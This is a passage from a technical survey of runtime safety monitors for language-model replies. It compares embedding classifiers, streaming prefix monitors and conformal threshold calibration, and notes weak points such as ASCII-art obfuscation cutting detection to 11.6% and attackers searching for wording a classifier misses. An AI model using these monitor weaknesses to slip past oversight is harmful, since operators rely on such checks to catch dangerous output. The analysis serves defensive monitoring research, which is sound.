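A small classifier is most likely to match a larger model when the harm shows in the topic or wording and the developer has labelled examples that resemble the texts it will check. The Sentence-BERT guardrail had both advantages on AEGIS. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that, under these conditions and with the same training examples, a sentence embedding of the instruction can be about as useful as a large model's hidden states. For many moderation tasks, better examples may therefore matter more than access to hidden states.

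The larger model is more likely to be the more accurate one when the monitor has to interpret a disguised request or judge whether alarming-sounding text is actually harmful. This advantage has limits. In *BELLS-O*, writing harmful words as ASCII art reduced the median detection rate across all systems to 11.6%.

Some judgments also require both the prompt and the reply, so an embedding classifier that receives only the reply would lack information it needs to make them. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) fine-tuned five classifiers on complete exchanges. Their precision rose to between 0.58 and 0.64 when they could read the reply as well as the prompt, but more than a third of their alarms were still wrong.

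The false alarm rate then determines how the classifier can be used. The evidence that a low-compute monitor can work at a 0.1% false alarm rate comes from hidden-state probes. The results for the Sentence-BERT guardrail and the prediction-error method are accuracies and F1 scores on test sets with many unsafe texts, so they don't support letting an embedding classifier end replies on its own in a service where harm is rare.

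Screening text for a stronger monitor, as in the cascades described earlier, is a much easier task. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard would send 91% of the toxic prompts to a second monitor at a threshold that also sent 10% of the harmless ones. An embedding classifier with similar error rates could remove most of the second monitor's workload, but it would miss 9% of the toxic prompts.

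## Judging a text before it is finished

A runtime monitor has to classify a reply from its prefix, the part generated so far. The missing text makes this harder and also leaves the correct classification unclear. If a reply is about to break a rule but has not yet done so, whether the monitor should raise an alarm depends on what its developer wants it to detect.

### What the right answer is for a prefix

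Developers use two definitions. A boundary label is 1 if a violation has already appeared in the prefix and 0 if not. A forecast is the probability that the finished reply will be a problem. For a prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of a reply, the forecast averages over every continuation $z$ that the model could write:

$$V(x,y_{1:t}) = \sum_{z} P(z\mid x,y_{1:t})\;H(x,\,y_{1:t}\,z)$$

Here $P$ is the model's probability of writing that continuation, and $H$ is 1 if the finished reply is problematic and 0 otherwise.

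Suppose a chatbot must not tell users to stop taking prescribed medicine, and someone asks why their blood pressure tablets make them dizzy. The reply and the percentages in this table are invented.

| Sentence added | Boundary label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0 | 5% |
| Dizziness is a common side effect of these tablets. | 0 | 6% |
| It usually goes away when people stop taking them. | 0 | 40% |
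| So leave them out for a week and see how you feel. | 1 | 100% |

The second sentence breaks no rule, but bad advice could easily follow it. Suppose the model now has a one in three chance of recommending a break from the tablets, which makes a violation certain and raises the forecast to 100%. Otherwise it writes something safer, such as a warning to ask a doctor first, and the forecast falls to 10%. An exact forecast always equals the average of its possible next values, weighted by their probabilities, so the current forecast is $\tfrac13\times100\%+\tfrac23\times10\%=40\%$.

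A monitor that follows the boundary label cannot stop this reply until the model has written the bad advice. That is early enough if a buffer holds back the newest sentence. If the user sees each word immediately, a forecast warns one sentence sooner, but an operator who stops every reply here also stops the 60% that would have been fine. The Bayes-optimal threshold described earlier gives the right choice between stopping now and never stopping. An operator who can wait for another sentence without showing it may do better than either.

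The forecast also depends on which model is writing. A cautious model would usually follow the second sentence with a warning, so the forecast might be 5% for that model and 40% for another. One embedding classifier can monitor several models, but any single score it gives this prefix will be wrong for at least one of these two.

### Learning a forecast from sampled continuations

Summing over every possible continuation is infeasible, so *Predict, Don't React* estimates the forecast by sampling. Its monitor, StreamGuard, is a fine-tuned language model. For each training example, four language models each wrote four continuations of a prefix from an existing reply. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored the 16 finished texts, and the average score became the training target for that prefix. If the true probability is 40% and the samples are independent, an average of 16 has a standard error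 of about 12 percentage points.

A method that takes less compute gives every prefix the label of the reply it came from. Trained on enough of these labels with log loss, a classifier learns the proportion of replies with a given opening that end badly. *Predict, Don't React* objects that the method would mark a first word such as "The" as unsafe whenever the reply ends badly, but "The" is also marked safe in the many harmless replies that it begins. The finished reply is in effect a single sampled continuation, so its label has a standard error of 49 points in the same example. Averaging 16 samples mainly reduces this noise, so it should help most when there are few labelled replies.

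StreamGuard's results depend on which models generate the continuations. With continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, it flagged 93.8% of unsafe replies by the end of the first unsafe sentence, and 5.2% of safe replies on a test of alarming-sounding but harmless text. With Qwen2.5 7B alone, both figures were lower, at 85.9% and 4.4%. Using the highest of the 16 scores instead of their average raised both rates, from 92.6% to 95.1% for timely detection and from 4.5% to 6.8% for false alarms.

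Each target is attached to a piece of text rather than to a model's internal vectors, so a developer could train an embedding classifier on the same data. The researchers reused the targets for smaller language models from other families. A Gemma model with 0.3 billion parameters flagged 91.3% of the unsafe replies on time, close to the 8-billion-parameter version's 92.6%, but its false alarm rate was 11.6%, compared with 4.5% for the larger version. An embedding classifier usually has an even smaller encoder, so there is reason to expect more false alarms from it.

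### Why classifiers trained on complete texts misjudge prefixes

A classifier trained on complete texts estimates the probability of a problem if the passage is the whole text, but a monitor should estimate the probability of a problem in a text that begins with the passage. The first two sentences about the tablets would be acceptable as a complete reply, so a perfect complete-text classifier would score them near 0%, even though a reply that begins with them has a 40% chance of containing a problem.

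A monitor that judges an unfinished text can also mistake a safe reply for a harmful one. A safe reply to an alarming question often describes the danger before warning against it, and until the warning appears, the text may resemble a harmful reply.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on conversations with language models. They fine-tuned four classifiers on complete replies, then ran each one after every token of the test replies. Their own Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) is a language model fine-tuned on labels for individual tokens. Each cell of the table gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

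| Base model | Complete reply | Same classifier at every token | SCM at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.0% / 3.1% | 96.5% / 9.3% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 94.5% / 3.2% | 90.6% / 12.4% | 95.2% / 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.3% / 1.9% | 98.7% / 20.8% | 98.0% / 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.3% / 6.7% | 98.4% / 36.8% | 97.2% / 2.3% |

ModernBERT is the closest of these to an embedding classifier because it is an encoder whose output goes to a small classifier, although Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder. Its false alarm rate tripled. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to training on complete texts but testing on prefixes. Repeated checking must also explain some of the increase, because a benign reply in their data averages 216 words, which gives the classifier more than 200 chances to raise a false alarm. They reduced this effect by requiring up to ten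 positive checks before an alarm, with the number chosen on validation data, but the comparison still cannot show how much of the increase comes from each cause.

The 7B comparison also makes SCM look better than it should, because SCM appears to beat even the classifier that reads complete replies. That 7B classifier did worse than its 1.5B version, so its training may have gone badly.

SentGuard, the sentence-level monitor described earlier, provides a second comparison. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, the version trained only on complete replies flagged 61.3% of unsafe replies within two sentences. Adding prefixes to the training data raised this to 88.7%. Yu and colleagues argue that the gain is not just the effect of a lower threshold, because it persists at later sentences. But a lower threshold would also raise detection there, and they do not report false alarm rates for this comparison.

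The same remedy takes little work for an embedding classifier. The developer cuts the labelled replies at the points where the monitor will check them, embeds the pieces and retrains the classifier, but leaves the encoder unchanged.

### Tokens, sentences or windows

The developer also has to choose how often to check. Frequent checks shorten the delay, but each additional check includes little new text and takes more computation.

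Checking after every token takes more computation with an embedding classifier than with a hidden-state probe, which reads vectors that the monitored model computes anyway. In most sentence encoders, every token vector also reflects later words, so the encoder has to reprocess the whole text whenever it grows. For a 200-token reply, checking after every token means encoding $1+2+\dots+200=20{,}100$ tokens. At the 250 tokens per second that Tan and colleagues measured for their encoder on a CPU, this would take about 80 seconds. Checking every ten tokens means encoding 2,100 tokens, which would take about 8 seconds, and a single check at the end would take less than one second. Faster hardware or a smaller encoder shortens these times without changing their ratio.

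Encoding each sentence separately keeps the total at 200 tokens, but it removes context. "So leave them out for a week and see how you feel" is dangerous advice only if "them" refers to the tablets. Overlapping fixed windows are a compromise, though a long window can let a whole reply through before the first check. Yu and colleagues timed their system on a test set whose replies averaged 160 tokens, fewer than the 200 in NVIDIA's default window.

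Checking a reply sentence by sentence adds little delay if the monitor runs while the model writes. Yu and colleagues replayed replies of 16 chunks with about 10 tokens each, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds per reply. When the model wrote the next chunk during each check, the added delay was only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because only the last check ran after the model had finished writing. At 320 tokens per second, the model finished each chunk before the check on the previous one had ended, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

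### False alarms accumulate

Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% per sentence and checks an acceptable reply of 40 sentences. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{40} = 0.331$$

or about 33%. Under any form of dependence, the probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 40%. It reaches 40% if no two false alarms ever occur in the same reply. At the other extreme, if all 40 checks always agree, it stays at 1%. Successive prefixes share most of their text, so real rates probably lie well below 33%, but only a test on whole replies can show how far below.

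An operator who wants at most 1% of acceptable replies to raise an alarm, however the checks depend on one another, has to limit each of the 40 checks to a false alarm rate of 0.025%. This can be stricter than necessary when the checks mostly agree. The operator can avoid this by setting the threshold from the highest score in each acceptable reply. The discussion of calibration covers the guarantee this provides.

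Yu and colleagues built the StreamSafe dataset from conversations with written-out reasoning. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model trained on complete replies, had an F1 score of 95.3% on the finished texts. When it checked the same kind of text sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe replies at some point. SentGuard flagged about 4.8% (calculated from the average over five benchmarks), but it had the advantage of training on prefixes from StreamSafe.

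To reduce false alarms, monitors often require more than one positive check. If errors were independent, requiring two positive sentences out of 40 would reduce the false alarm rate from 33% to 6%, and requiring two in a row would reduce it to about 0.4%. The actual reduction is smaller because a phrase that causes a false positive at one check is usually still in the text at the next. When Li and colleagues raised the required number of harmful tokens from one to ten, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the detection rate fell from about 99% to 91%.

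*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model instead. When a token-level guard raises an alarm, a verifier writes a short prediction of how the reply will continue, reasons about the reply and the prediction together, and classifies them as safe or unsafe. The system stops the reply only if both models classify it as unsafe. The share of requests wrongly blocked fell from 28.7% to 7.2% on four sets of sensitive but harmless material, while the share of successful attacks rose from 12.0% to 12.5%. The guard and the verifier are both fine-tuned language models, but an embedding classifier could trigger the same verifier.

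If a classifier's forecast were exact, repeated checks would not cause false alarms to accumulate. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is problematic and the monitor raises an alarm when the forecast first reaches 50%. At least half of the flagged replies will then turn out to be problematic, however many checks came before. The forecast averages 0.1% at the start, and its average stays the same up to the moment of the alarm, so at most 0.2% of replies can reach 50%. The false alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.1%. No real classifier is exact, but this shows that false alarms accumulate because of errors in the scores rather than frequent checking.

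### Evidence accumulates too

A longer text also gives the monitor more evidence. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) analysed how length helps to distinguish machine-written from human text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. If the two sources differ at all and each provides independent samples, the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially as the number of samples grows. Under these conditions, even a very weak signal in each sentence is enough to tell the sources apart if the text is long enough.

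The same reasoning applies to a monitor when a problem leaves a trace in every sentence. Suppose each sentence gets an independent score with variance 1, and the mean is 0 in acceptable replies and 0.5 in problematic ones. If the monitor averages the scores of $n$ sentences and sets its threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%, its detection rate is

$$\Phi\big(0.5\sqrt{n}-2.33\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 3% for one sentence, 23% for 10 and 80% for 40. The improvement comes at the price of delay, since an unbuffered user has read ten sentences by the time the monitor catches even a quarter of the problems.

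Averaging weakens the signal from a problem confined to one sentence, as it did for the averaged probes described earlier. The next table compares averaging with a monitor that raises an alarm if any sentence scores above a threshold. Each reply has 40 sentences, and both monitors have a false alarm rate of 1% per reply.

| Where the problem appears | Average of all sentences | Highest single sentence |
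|---|---|---|
| Every sentence, mean score 0.5 | 80% | 6% |
| One sentence, mean score 4 | 5% | 70% |

Machine authorship fits the top row because one source writes the whole text, and a persistently hostile tone may fit it too. One dangerous instruction in an otherwise ordinary reply fits the bottom row. FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues built to train SCM, lies between the two, because 46% of the sentences in its harmful replies to harmful prompts are marked as harmful. A developer could combine both kinds of score, but would have to lower the false alarm rate of each to keep the overall rate the same.

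Sentences in a reply are not independent either. A tenth sentence that restates the ninth adds little evidence, so real monitors should gain less from length than this calculation suggests.

### What the published monitors detect, and when

None of the streaming monitors with detailed results uses fixed sentence embeddings. SCM, SentGuard and StreamGuard are fine-tuned language models that take text as input. Two others are hidden-state probes. In *SafeNudge*, Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) classify the last token's vector from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They call this vector a sentence embedding, but it comes from the monitored model. BRT-Align, from Karnik and Bansal's (2025) *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, uses the last token's vector at layer 20.

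| Monitor | Input | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| SCM | Text | Whether a token belongs to a harmful sentence |
| SentGuard | Text | The safety of the prefix at each sentence end |
| StreamGuard | Text | The average harm of sampled continuations |
| SafeNudge | Hidden state | Whether the reply follows a successful attack |
| BRT-Align | Hidden state | The worst point on the rest of the reply |

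The quality of the labels limits what these results show. FineHarm contains about 29,000 prompts with replies. A language model labelled each sentence, and Li and colleagues then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, because they had found two more refined methods unreliable. SCM therefore learns that "knife" is harmful in one sentence and harmless in another, but the labels don't identify which word made the sentence harmful. During training, a second classifier predicts the label of the whole reply, and a penalty applies when it predicts harm but no token score does. Removing the penalty from the 7B model reduced detection from 97.2% to 92.4% and false alarms from 2.3% to 0.7%, so part of the penalty's effect was to trade fewer misses for more false alarms.

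On average, SCM stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens. Harmful replies in FineHarm average 416 words, so a user would typically have received roughly 75 words before the stop, unless a buffer held them back.

A monitor can score well on measures of early detection by raising alarms readily. SentGuard flagged 96.4% of the unsafe replies in Safe-RLHF within one sentence, but it also flagged 15.2% of the safe ones at some point. StreamGuard's timing test contains only unsafe replies, 813 of them, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. StreamGuard was on time for 92.6%, late for 2.5% and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learns boundary labels, was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. The two had almost the same false alarm rate (4.5% and 4.6%) on a separate test of safe replies that sound alarming, so StreamGuard's forecasting seems to help a little.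 The test provides less evidence about forecasting over several sentences, because in 91% of the replies the first sentence is already unsafe.

SafeNudge raises alarms earlier still, within the first 5 to 20 tokens of a reply to an attack. Fonseca and colleagues trained its classifier on 3,900 vectors, which matches one vector for each of five replies to 780 prompts, so it apparently learned from complete replies. It may work on prefixes because it is detecting the request rather than the reply, since the hidden state also reflects the prompt and the unsafe training examples all follow harmful prompts. An embedding classifier that is given only the reply would lack this information, although a developer could embed the prompt with the reply.

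The best SafeNudge classifier detected 97% of unsafe examples in held-out data, 88% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 92%. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged more than 10% of safe examples. Fonseca and colleagues warn that it generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks.

BRT-Align borrows from reachability analysis, a method that engineers use to find the states from which a vehicle or aircraft can no longer avoid a failure. Let $c(y_{1:k})$ be the probability, according to an existing classifier of offensive tweets, that the first $k$ tokens are offensive. Up to a change of sign, BRT-Align learns to predict

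$$\max_{t\le k\le T}\; c(y_{1:k})$$

the highest value that this probability will reach between now and the end of the reply. It raises an alarm when the prediction is at least 0.5. Karnik and Bansal assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. The continuation is then fixed, so the true forecast for any prefix is 0 or 1, and all remaining uncertainty is the monitor's. Most chatbots sample tokens at random, and the same prefix can then lead to both safe and unsafe replies.

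BRT-Align detected 98.5% of the offensive replies that Llama 2 7B gave to BeaverTails prompts, and flagged 25.0% of the other replies. A simpler version, which learns only the score of the finished reply, detected 96.0% and flagged 16.1%. Since 14.1% of the replies were offensive, about 39% of the main version's alarms were correct, compared with about 50% of the simpler version's. The test disadvantages the main version because it counts a reply as offensive only if the finished text is. A reply that looked offensive halfway through but not at the end therefore counts as a false alarm if flagged. The labels also come from the kind of complete-text classifier that misjudges prefixes.

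In exchange, the main version gave earlier warnings. Its first correct alarm came after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the language model, compared with 10 to 29 for the simpler version. Karnik and Bansal estimate that it anticipates offensive text by 7 to 10 tokens. That is less than a typical sentence, so an embedding classifier that checks only at sentence ends could not use the warning.

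### When an alarm triggers another attempt

Instead of ending the reply, the system can let the model try again. This is better for a user who would otherwise lose a good answer to a false alarm, but it can make missed problems more common. Take a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and suppose that a disguised request makes 99% of the model's replies harmful. If the system halts at the first alarm, the user gets a harmful reply 9.9% of the time. If it instead generates new replies until one passes, the share of harmful ones among those that pass is

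$$\frac{0.99\times0.10}{0.99\times0.10+0.01\times0.95} = 91\%$$

because the few acceptable replies are rarer than the monitor's misses. With an ordinary prompt, for which 1% of replies are harmful, the same procedure leaves only about 0.1%. A limit on the number of attempts therefore matters most for the requests that cause the most alarms.

When its monitor raises an alarm partway through a reply, SafeNudge makes one attempt to correct it. It inserts a hidden passage stating that the model was about to produce something unsafe and will now be careful, and the model continues from there. Fonseca and colleagues tested 260 harmful prompts and forced every reply to begin as if the model had agreed to the request. WildGuard rated 78.8% of replies unsafe without SafeNudge and 45.0% with it. On a version of the model with its safety training removed, the share fell only from 98.5% to 93.5%. Even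 when the monitor identifies the right moment to intervene, the correction depends on how the monitored model responds to the inserted passage.

A system can also use the monitor's score to choose each token. Let $V_a$ be the probability that a reply with a given prefix ends up acceptable, which is one minus the forecast. The system multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by $V_a$ for the resulting prefix, then samples from the rescaled probabilities. If $V_a$ is exact, the finished replies follow the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable replies. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in $V_a$ can build up over a long reply.

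In their example, a model picks each token at random from *a*, *b* and *c*, and a reply is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The correct procedure picks *a* and *b* equally often. If the monitor is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the system picks *a* with probability $1.1/2.1=52.4\%$ at each step. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is then 2.4% for a single token, about 19% for 100 tokens and about 55% for 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to the size of the error times the square root of the length, until it approaches its maximum.

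The replies in this example never contain a *c*, so the accumulated error distorts which acceptable replies appear but doesn't make any of them unacceptable. A delayed score causes a different problem. In a second example, each token is 0 or 1, and the ideal procedure chooses 1 with probability 0.73. The monitor's score is exact but always one token late. Both possible next tokens therefore have the same score, and the system chooses 1 only half the time, as it would with no monitor.

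A late score can still show that the previous choice was bad, and Rohatgi and colleagues use this in a method called VGB. It treats unfinished replies as points on a branching tree and moves between them at random, either adding a token or deleting the last one. The monitor's scores and the model's probabilities determine the chance of each move. If the scores for finished replies are right, then given enough steps the finished replies follow the correct distribution, even if the scores for unfinished replies are imperfect. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for a broad class of errors the result does not get worse as replies get longer.

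An operator with an embedding classifier may not meet the method's conditions. The method needs the model's probability for each next token, which providers of closed models often withhold, and the classifier's score for the finished reply can be wrong. The basic error model also limits the ratio between a score and the true value. If only 0.1% of continuations would be acceptable for a harmful request, a classifier that estimates 1% is off by a factor of ten, though this error would hardly change its result on an ordinary accuracy test.

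## What a calibrated threshold guarantees

An operator needs a calibration set, a collection of labelled replies held back from training, to measure how many acceptable replies a given threshold would interrupt. Conformal risk control uses those measurements to set a threshold with a proven limit on one error rate. It does not change the classifier's scores, and the limit holds for any classifier, even a useless one.

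### From calibration set to threshold

Schirmer and colleagues apply the rule to a monitor that checks a reply repeatedly. At step $t$, the monitor's signal $s_t$ estimates the probability that the reply is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the signal falls below a threshold $\lambda$, so a higher threshold means more alarms. For an embedding classifier that estimates the probability of a problem, the signal would be one minus that estimate.

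To limit false alarms, the operator takes $n$ acceptable replies and runs the monitor on each from beginning to end. For every candidate threshold, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of these replies that set off at least one alarm. If $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, the operator chooses

$$\hat{\lambda} = \max\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon\Big\}$$

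If the monitor flags $k$ of the $n$ replies, the left side equals $(k+1)/(n+1)$. With 99 acceptable replies and a limit of 5%, $(k+1)/100$ can be at most 0.05, so the monitor may flag at most 4 of them. With 18 replies, the left side is at least 1/19, or about 5.3%, even if the monitor flags none, so no threshold meets the limit. The operator therefore needs at least 19 replies.

The proof for this case reduces each reply to one number, its lowest signal, because a reply sets off an alarm exactly when that number is below the threshold. In the example, the highest permitted threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 99 numbers. A new acceptable reply causes a false alarm only if its number is below that threshold, which would put it among the five lowest of all 100. If the new reply is exchangeable with the calibration replies, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the probability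 of a false alarm is at most 5%.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves the result for any bounded loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. For example, an operator could count an interrupted medical answer as five times as bad as interrupted small talk. The proof adds the new reply to the calibration set and, because its loss is unknown, assumes the largest possible value. This assumption gives the term $1/(n+1)$ in the formula above.

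The same reasoning explains why repeated checks need no further correction. An operator who limits false alarms on each check separately has to allow for how they accumulate over a reply, as described earlier. The lowest signal in a calibration reply already accounts for every check on that reply, however the checks depend on one another. The operator does have to check the calibration replies on the same schedule as the deployed ones and let them run to their normal length, with halting switched off. The limit is no longer guaranteed if the operator calibrates on one check per finished reply and then runs the monitor at every sentence.

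### On average or with high probability

The 5% is an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation in the theorem is taken over both the calibration data and the new data point. An operator has only one calibration set, which may happen to give a threshold that is too high. If no two replies in the example have the same lowest signal, the true false alarm rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5%. The rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets and exceeds 8% for about 9% of them.

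A stricter method limits how often this happens. The operator picks a small probability $\delta$ and requires that

$$P\big(R(\hat{\lambda}) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $R$ is the true false alarm rate and the probability is over calibration sets. To achieve this, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate at each threshold and takes the highest threshold whose bound is within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. For errors that either happen or don't, an exact binomial bound is tighter, and the next table uses it with $\delta=5\%$. The first three rows assume 99 acceptable replies and a limit of 5%.

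| | Control on average | Control with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration replies the monitor may flag | 4 | 1 |
| True false alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 44% | 4% |
| Replies needed for a limit of 5% | 19 | 59 |
| Replies needed for a limit of 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The stricter method gives a lower threshold, so the monitor misses more problems. At the sample sizes in the last row, the monitor is not allowed to flag any calibration replies, so the threshold cannot be higher than the lowest signal in the set. One harmful reply mislabelled as acceptable could then make the monitor miss most other harmful replies.

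### What the limit leaves open

A limit on false alarms does not guarantee detection. If a classifier scored replies at random, calibration would still hold its false alarm rate to 5%, but the classifier would catch only about 5% of problematic replies.

An operator can limit missed detections instead. The formula is the same, except that the calibration set contains only problematic replies, $\hat{R}$ is the share of them that the monitor misses, and the operator takes the lowest qualifying threshold rather than the highest. One threshold can meet both limits only if the classifier separates the two classes well enough. A calibration set of problematic replies is also harder to collect, because ordinary traffic supplies thousands of acceptable replies but few problematic ones. The problematic replies an operator has already found may not resemble those the next attacker will elicit.

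Neither limit applies to each input separately. Suppose 90% of acceptable replies are in English, and the monitor flags 1% of these and 41% of acceptable replies in other languages. The overall rate is $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times41\%=5\%$, so the limit holds even though the monitor is nearly unusable in those other languages. When problems are rare, most alarms can still be false even if the limit holds.

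Both limits also depend on exchangeability. If an attacker searches for wording that the classifier misses, the resulting text does not come from the calibration distribution, so a limit on missed detections no longer applies. A limit on false alarms among ordinary users may still hold. Operators can also break exchangeability by comparing several classifiers on the calibration set and keeping the one that performs best on it. Changes in topics, users or the monitored model can break it too.

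### Tests with language models as the signal

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of control on three datasets. All their signals came from language models, and none was a sentence embedding. Their method could be applied to an embedding classifier's score without modification, but the detection rates they report do not apply to such a classifier.

On MATH, a collection of mathematical problems, the monitor had to detect wrong solutions while a model was writing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The signal came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to judge each step of a solution. Both thresholding methods kept false alarms within their limits. As expected, the method that controls false alarms on average detected more wrong solutions than the one that controls them with high probability.

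The comparison was with E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that tests the whole history of signals instead of the latest one. At each step it computes

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(s_{1:t})}{p_1(s_{1:t})}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probability densities of the signals so far in wrong and correct solutions. For a correct solution, $M_t$ has an average of 1 at every step, and a result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches $1/\epsilon$ to at most $\epsilon$. With a limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the signals are 20 times as probable for a wrong solution as for a correct one.

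This limit also holds for any number of checks, but only if the densities are exact. In practice, a separate classifier for each step estimates the ratio, and errors in those estimates can break the guarantee. On Mistral's solutions, the basic version of E-valuator exceeded both its 5% and 10% limits. A second version sets the alarm level from the highest value that $M_t$ reaches in each held-out correct solution, much as Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on whole replies. That version stayed within its limits.

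The simple thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than E-valuator did. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the wrong solutions that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches mostly obvious errors will look fast. They also report that E-valuator detected more of the wrong solutions than the simple thresholds did.

The other two datasets concern harmful text. One is FineHarm, where the signal came from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of SCM, the streaming monitor described earlier. The other is a set of conversations in which people working with Anthropic tried to provoke harmful replies. Its signal came from Llama Guard, which read the conversation up to each turn. All the monitors stayed within their false alarm limits on both datasets. Detection was close to 1 on FineHarm but below 0.8 on the Anthropic conversations.

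Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap to the signal, because SCM was fine-tuned on FineHarm's own training set and Llama Guard was not trained for this kind of task. That explanation is plausible, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. A further test on MATH changed only the signal, replacing the Qwen model's score with the lowest probability that Mistral had given to any token in the step, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, detection fell from above 90% to about 50%.

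When Schirmer and colleagues limited missed detections on MATH instead, the limit again held, but the false alarm rate was high at strict limits. It was higher for Claude than for Mistral, and they link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. A larger share cannot raise the rate directly, because the rate is calculated only among correct solutions. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those may be harder to spot.

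In all these experiments, the calibration and test examples came from the same dataset, so exchangeability held by design. The results confirm that the method works under the theorem's assumptions, but the experiments didn't test what happens when deployment data differ from calibration data.

### A guarantee that holds and is useless

Schirmer and colleagues knew of no earlier language-model monitor with a guarantee on missed detections. Debu Sinha's December 2025 preprint, *The Semantic Illusion*, had calibrated detectors to such a guarantee, but for finished rather than unfinished responses. It concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers using documents from a search system. A hallucination here is a response that the documents do not support.

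Sinha's main detector averages three numbers, and a higher average should indicate a hallucination. The first is the cosine distance between the embedding of the response and that of the closest sentence in the source. The second is one minus the probability, estimated by a language-inference model, that the response follows from the source. The third is the share of content words in the response that barely overlap with the source.

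The threshold had to catch 95% of hallucinations. For a calibration set of 629, the formula allows at most 30 misses. Sinha claims in the introduction that the threshold achieves this detection rate with high probability, but split conformal prediction, the method used, guarantees it only on average. At about 95% detection, the false alarm rates were as follows:

| Dataset | Where the hallucinations come from | False alarm rate |
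|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped in answers from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote wrong answers | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 wrote biographies | 50% |

The guarantee held on HaluEval, where the detector caught 94.5% of the hallucinations, but it did so by flagging every faithful response as well. The first version of the preprint gives enough detail to show how little information the score contained. Hallucinated responses had an average score of 0.332 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and faithful ones 0.302 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If both sets of scores are normally distributed,

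$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.332-0.302}{\sqrt{0.14^2+0.12^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.163) \approx 0.56$$

which is barely better than guessing. Catching 95% of the hallucinations would mean flagging about 95% of the faithful responses, and a monitor that flagged 95% of all responses at random would do equally well.

Sinha suggests using embeddings as a first filter and sending only uncertain cases to a language model. On HaluEval, at this detection rate, the filter would send every faithful response to the language model and still miss 5% of the hallucinations, so it would save almost no calls to the model.

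### Checking the figures

Some of the reported false alarms may come from an error in the decision rule. Sinha's revised version defines a high score as a sign of hallucination, but its printed rule flags responses that score at or below the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, the means and standard deviations above are enough to calculate the results of flagging scores on either side of the threshold.

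| Detection rate | False alarms reported | Calculated, flagging high scores | Calculated, flagging low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| 67% | about 78% | 60% | 78% |

The reported figures are more consistent with a threshold applied in the wrong direction. This does not prove a mistake, since the real scores may be far from normally distributed. The same mistake on Natural Questions would also have flagged nearly every faithful answer, but Sinha reports that none was flagged. Even with the threshold applied in the right direction, a monitor with these scores would be useless.

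The revision also gives a higher AUC for the three-part average on HaluEval, 0.81 compared with the 0.56 implied by the first version's figures, but it still reports 100% false alarms. As the earlier examples of normally distributed scores showed, a detector can have a high AUC and still have a very high false alarm rate. According to Sinha, this happens here because the language-inference model rates some hallucinations as almost perfectly faithful, so a detector that relies on its entailment probability must flag everything below 0.999 to catch 95% of hallucinations.

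The false alarm rate can reach 100% here only if about 5% of hallucinated responses score above 0.999 and almost no faithful ones do. The average entailment probability was 0.93 for faithful responses and 0.42 for hallucinated ones, so this pattern would be strange but not impossible.

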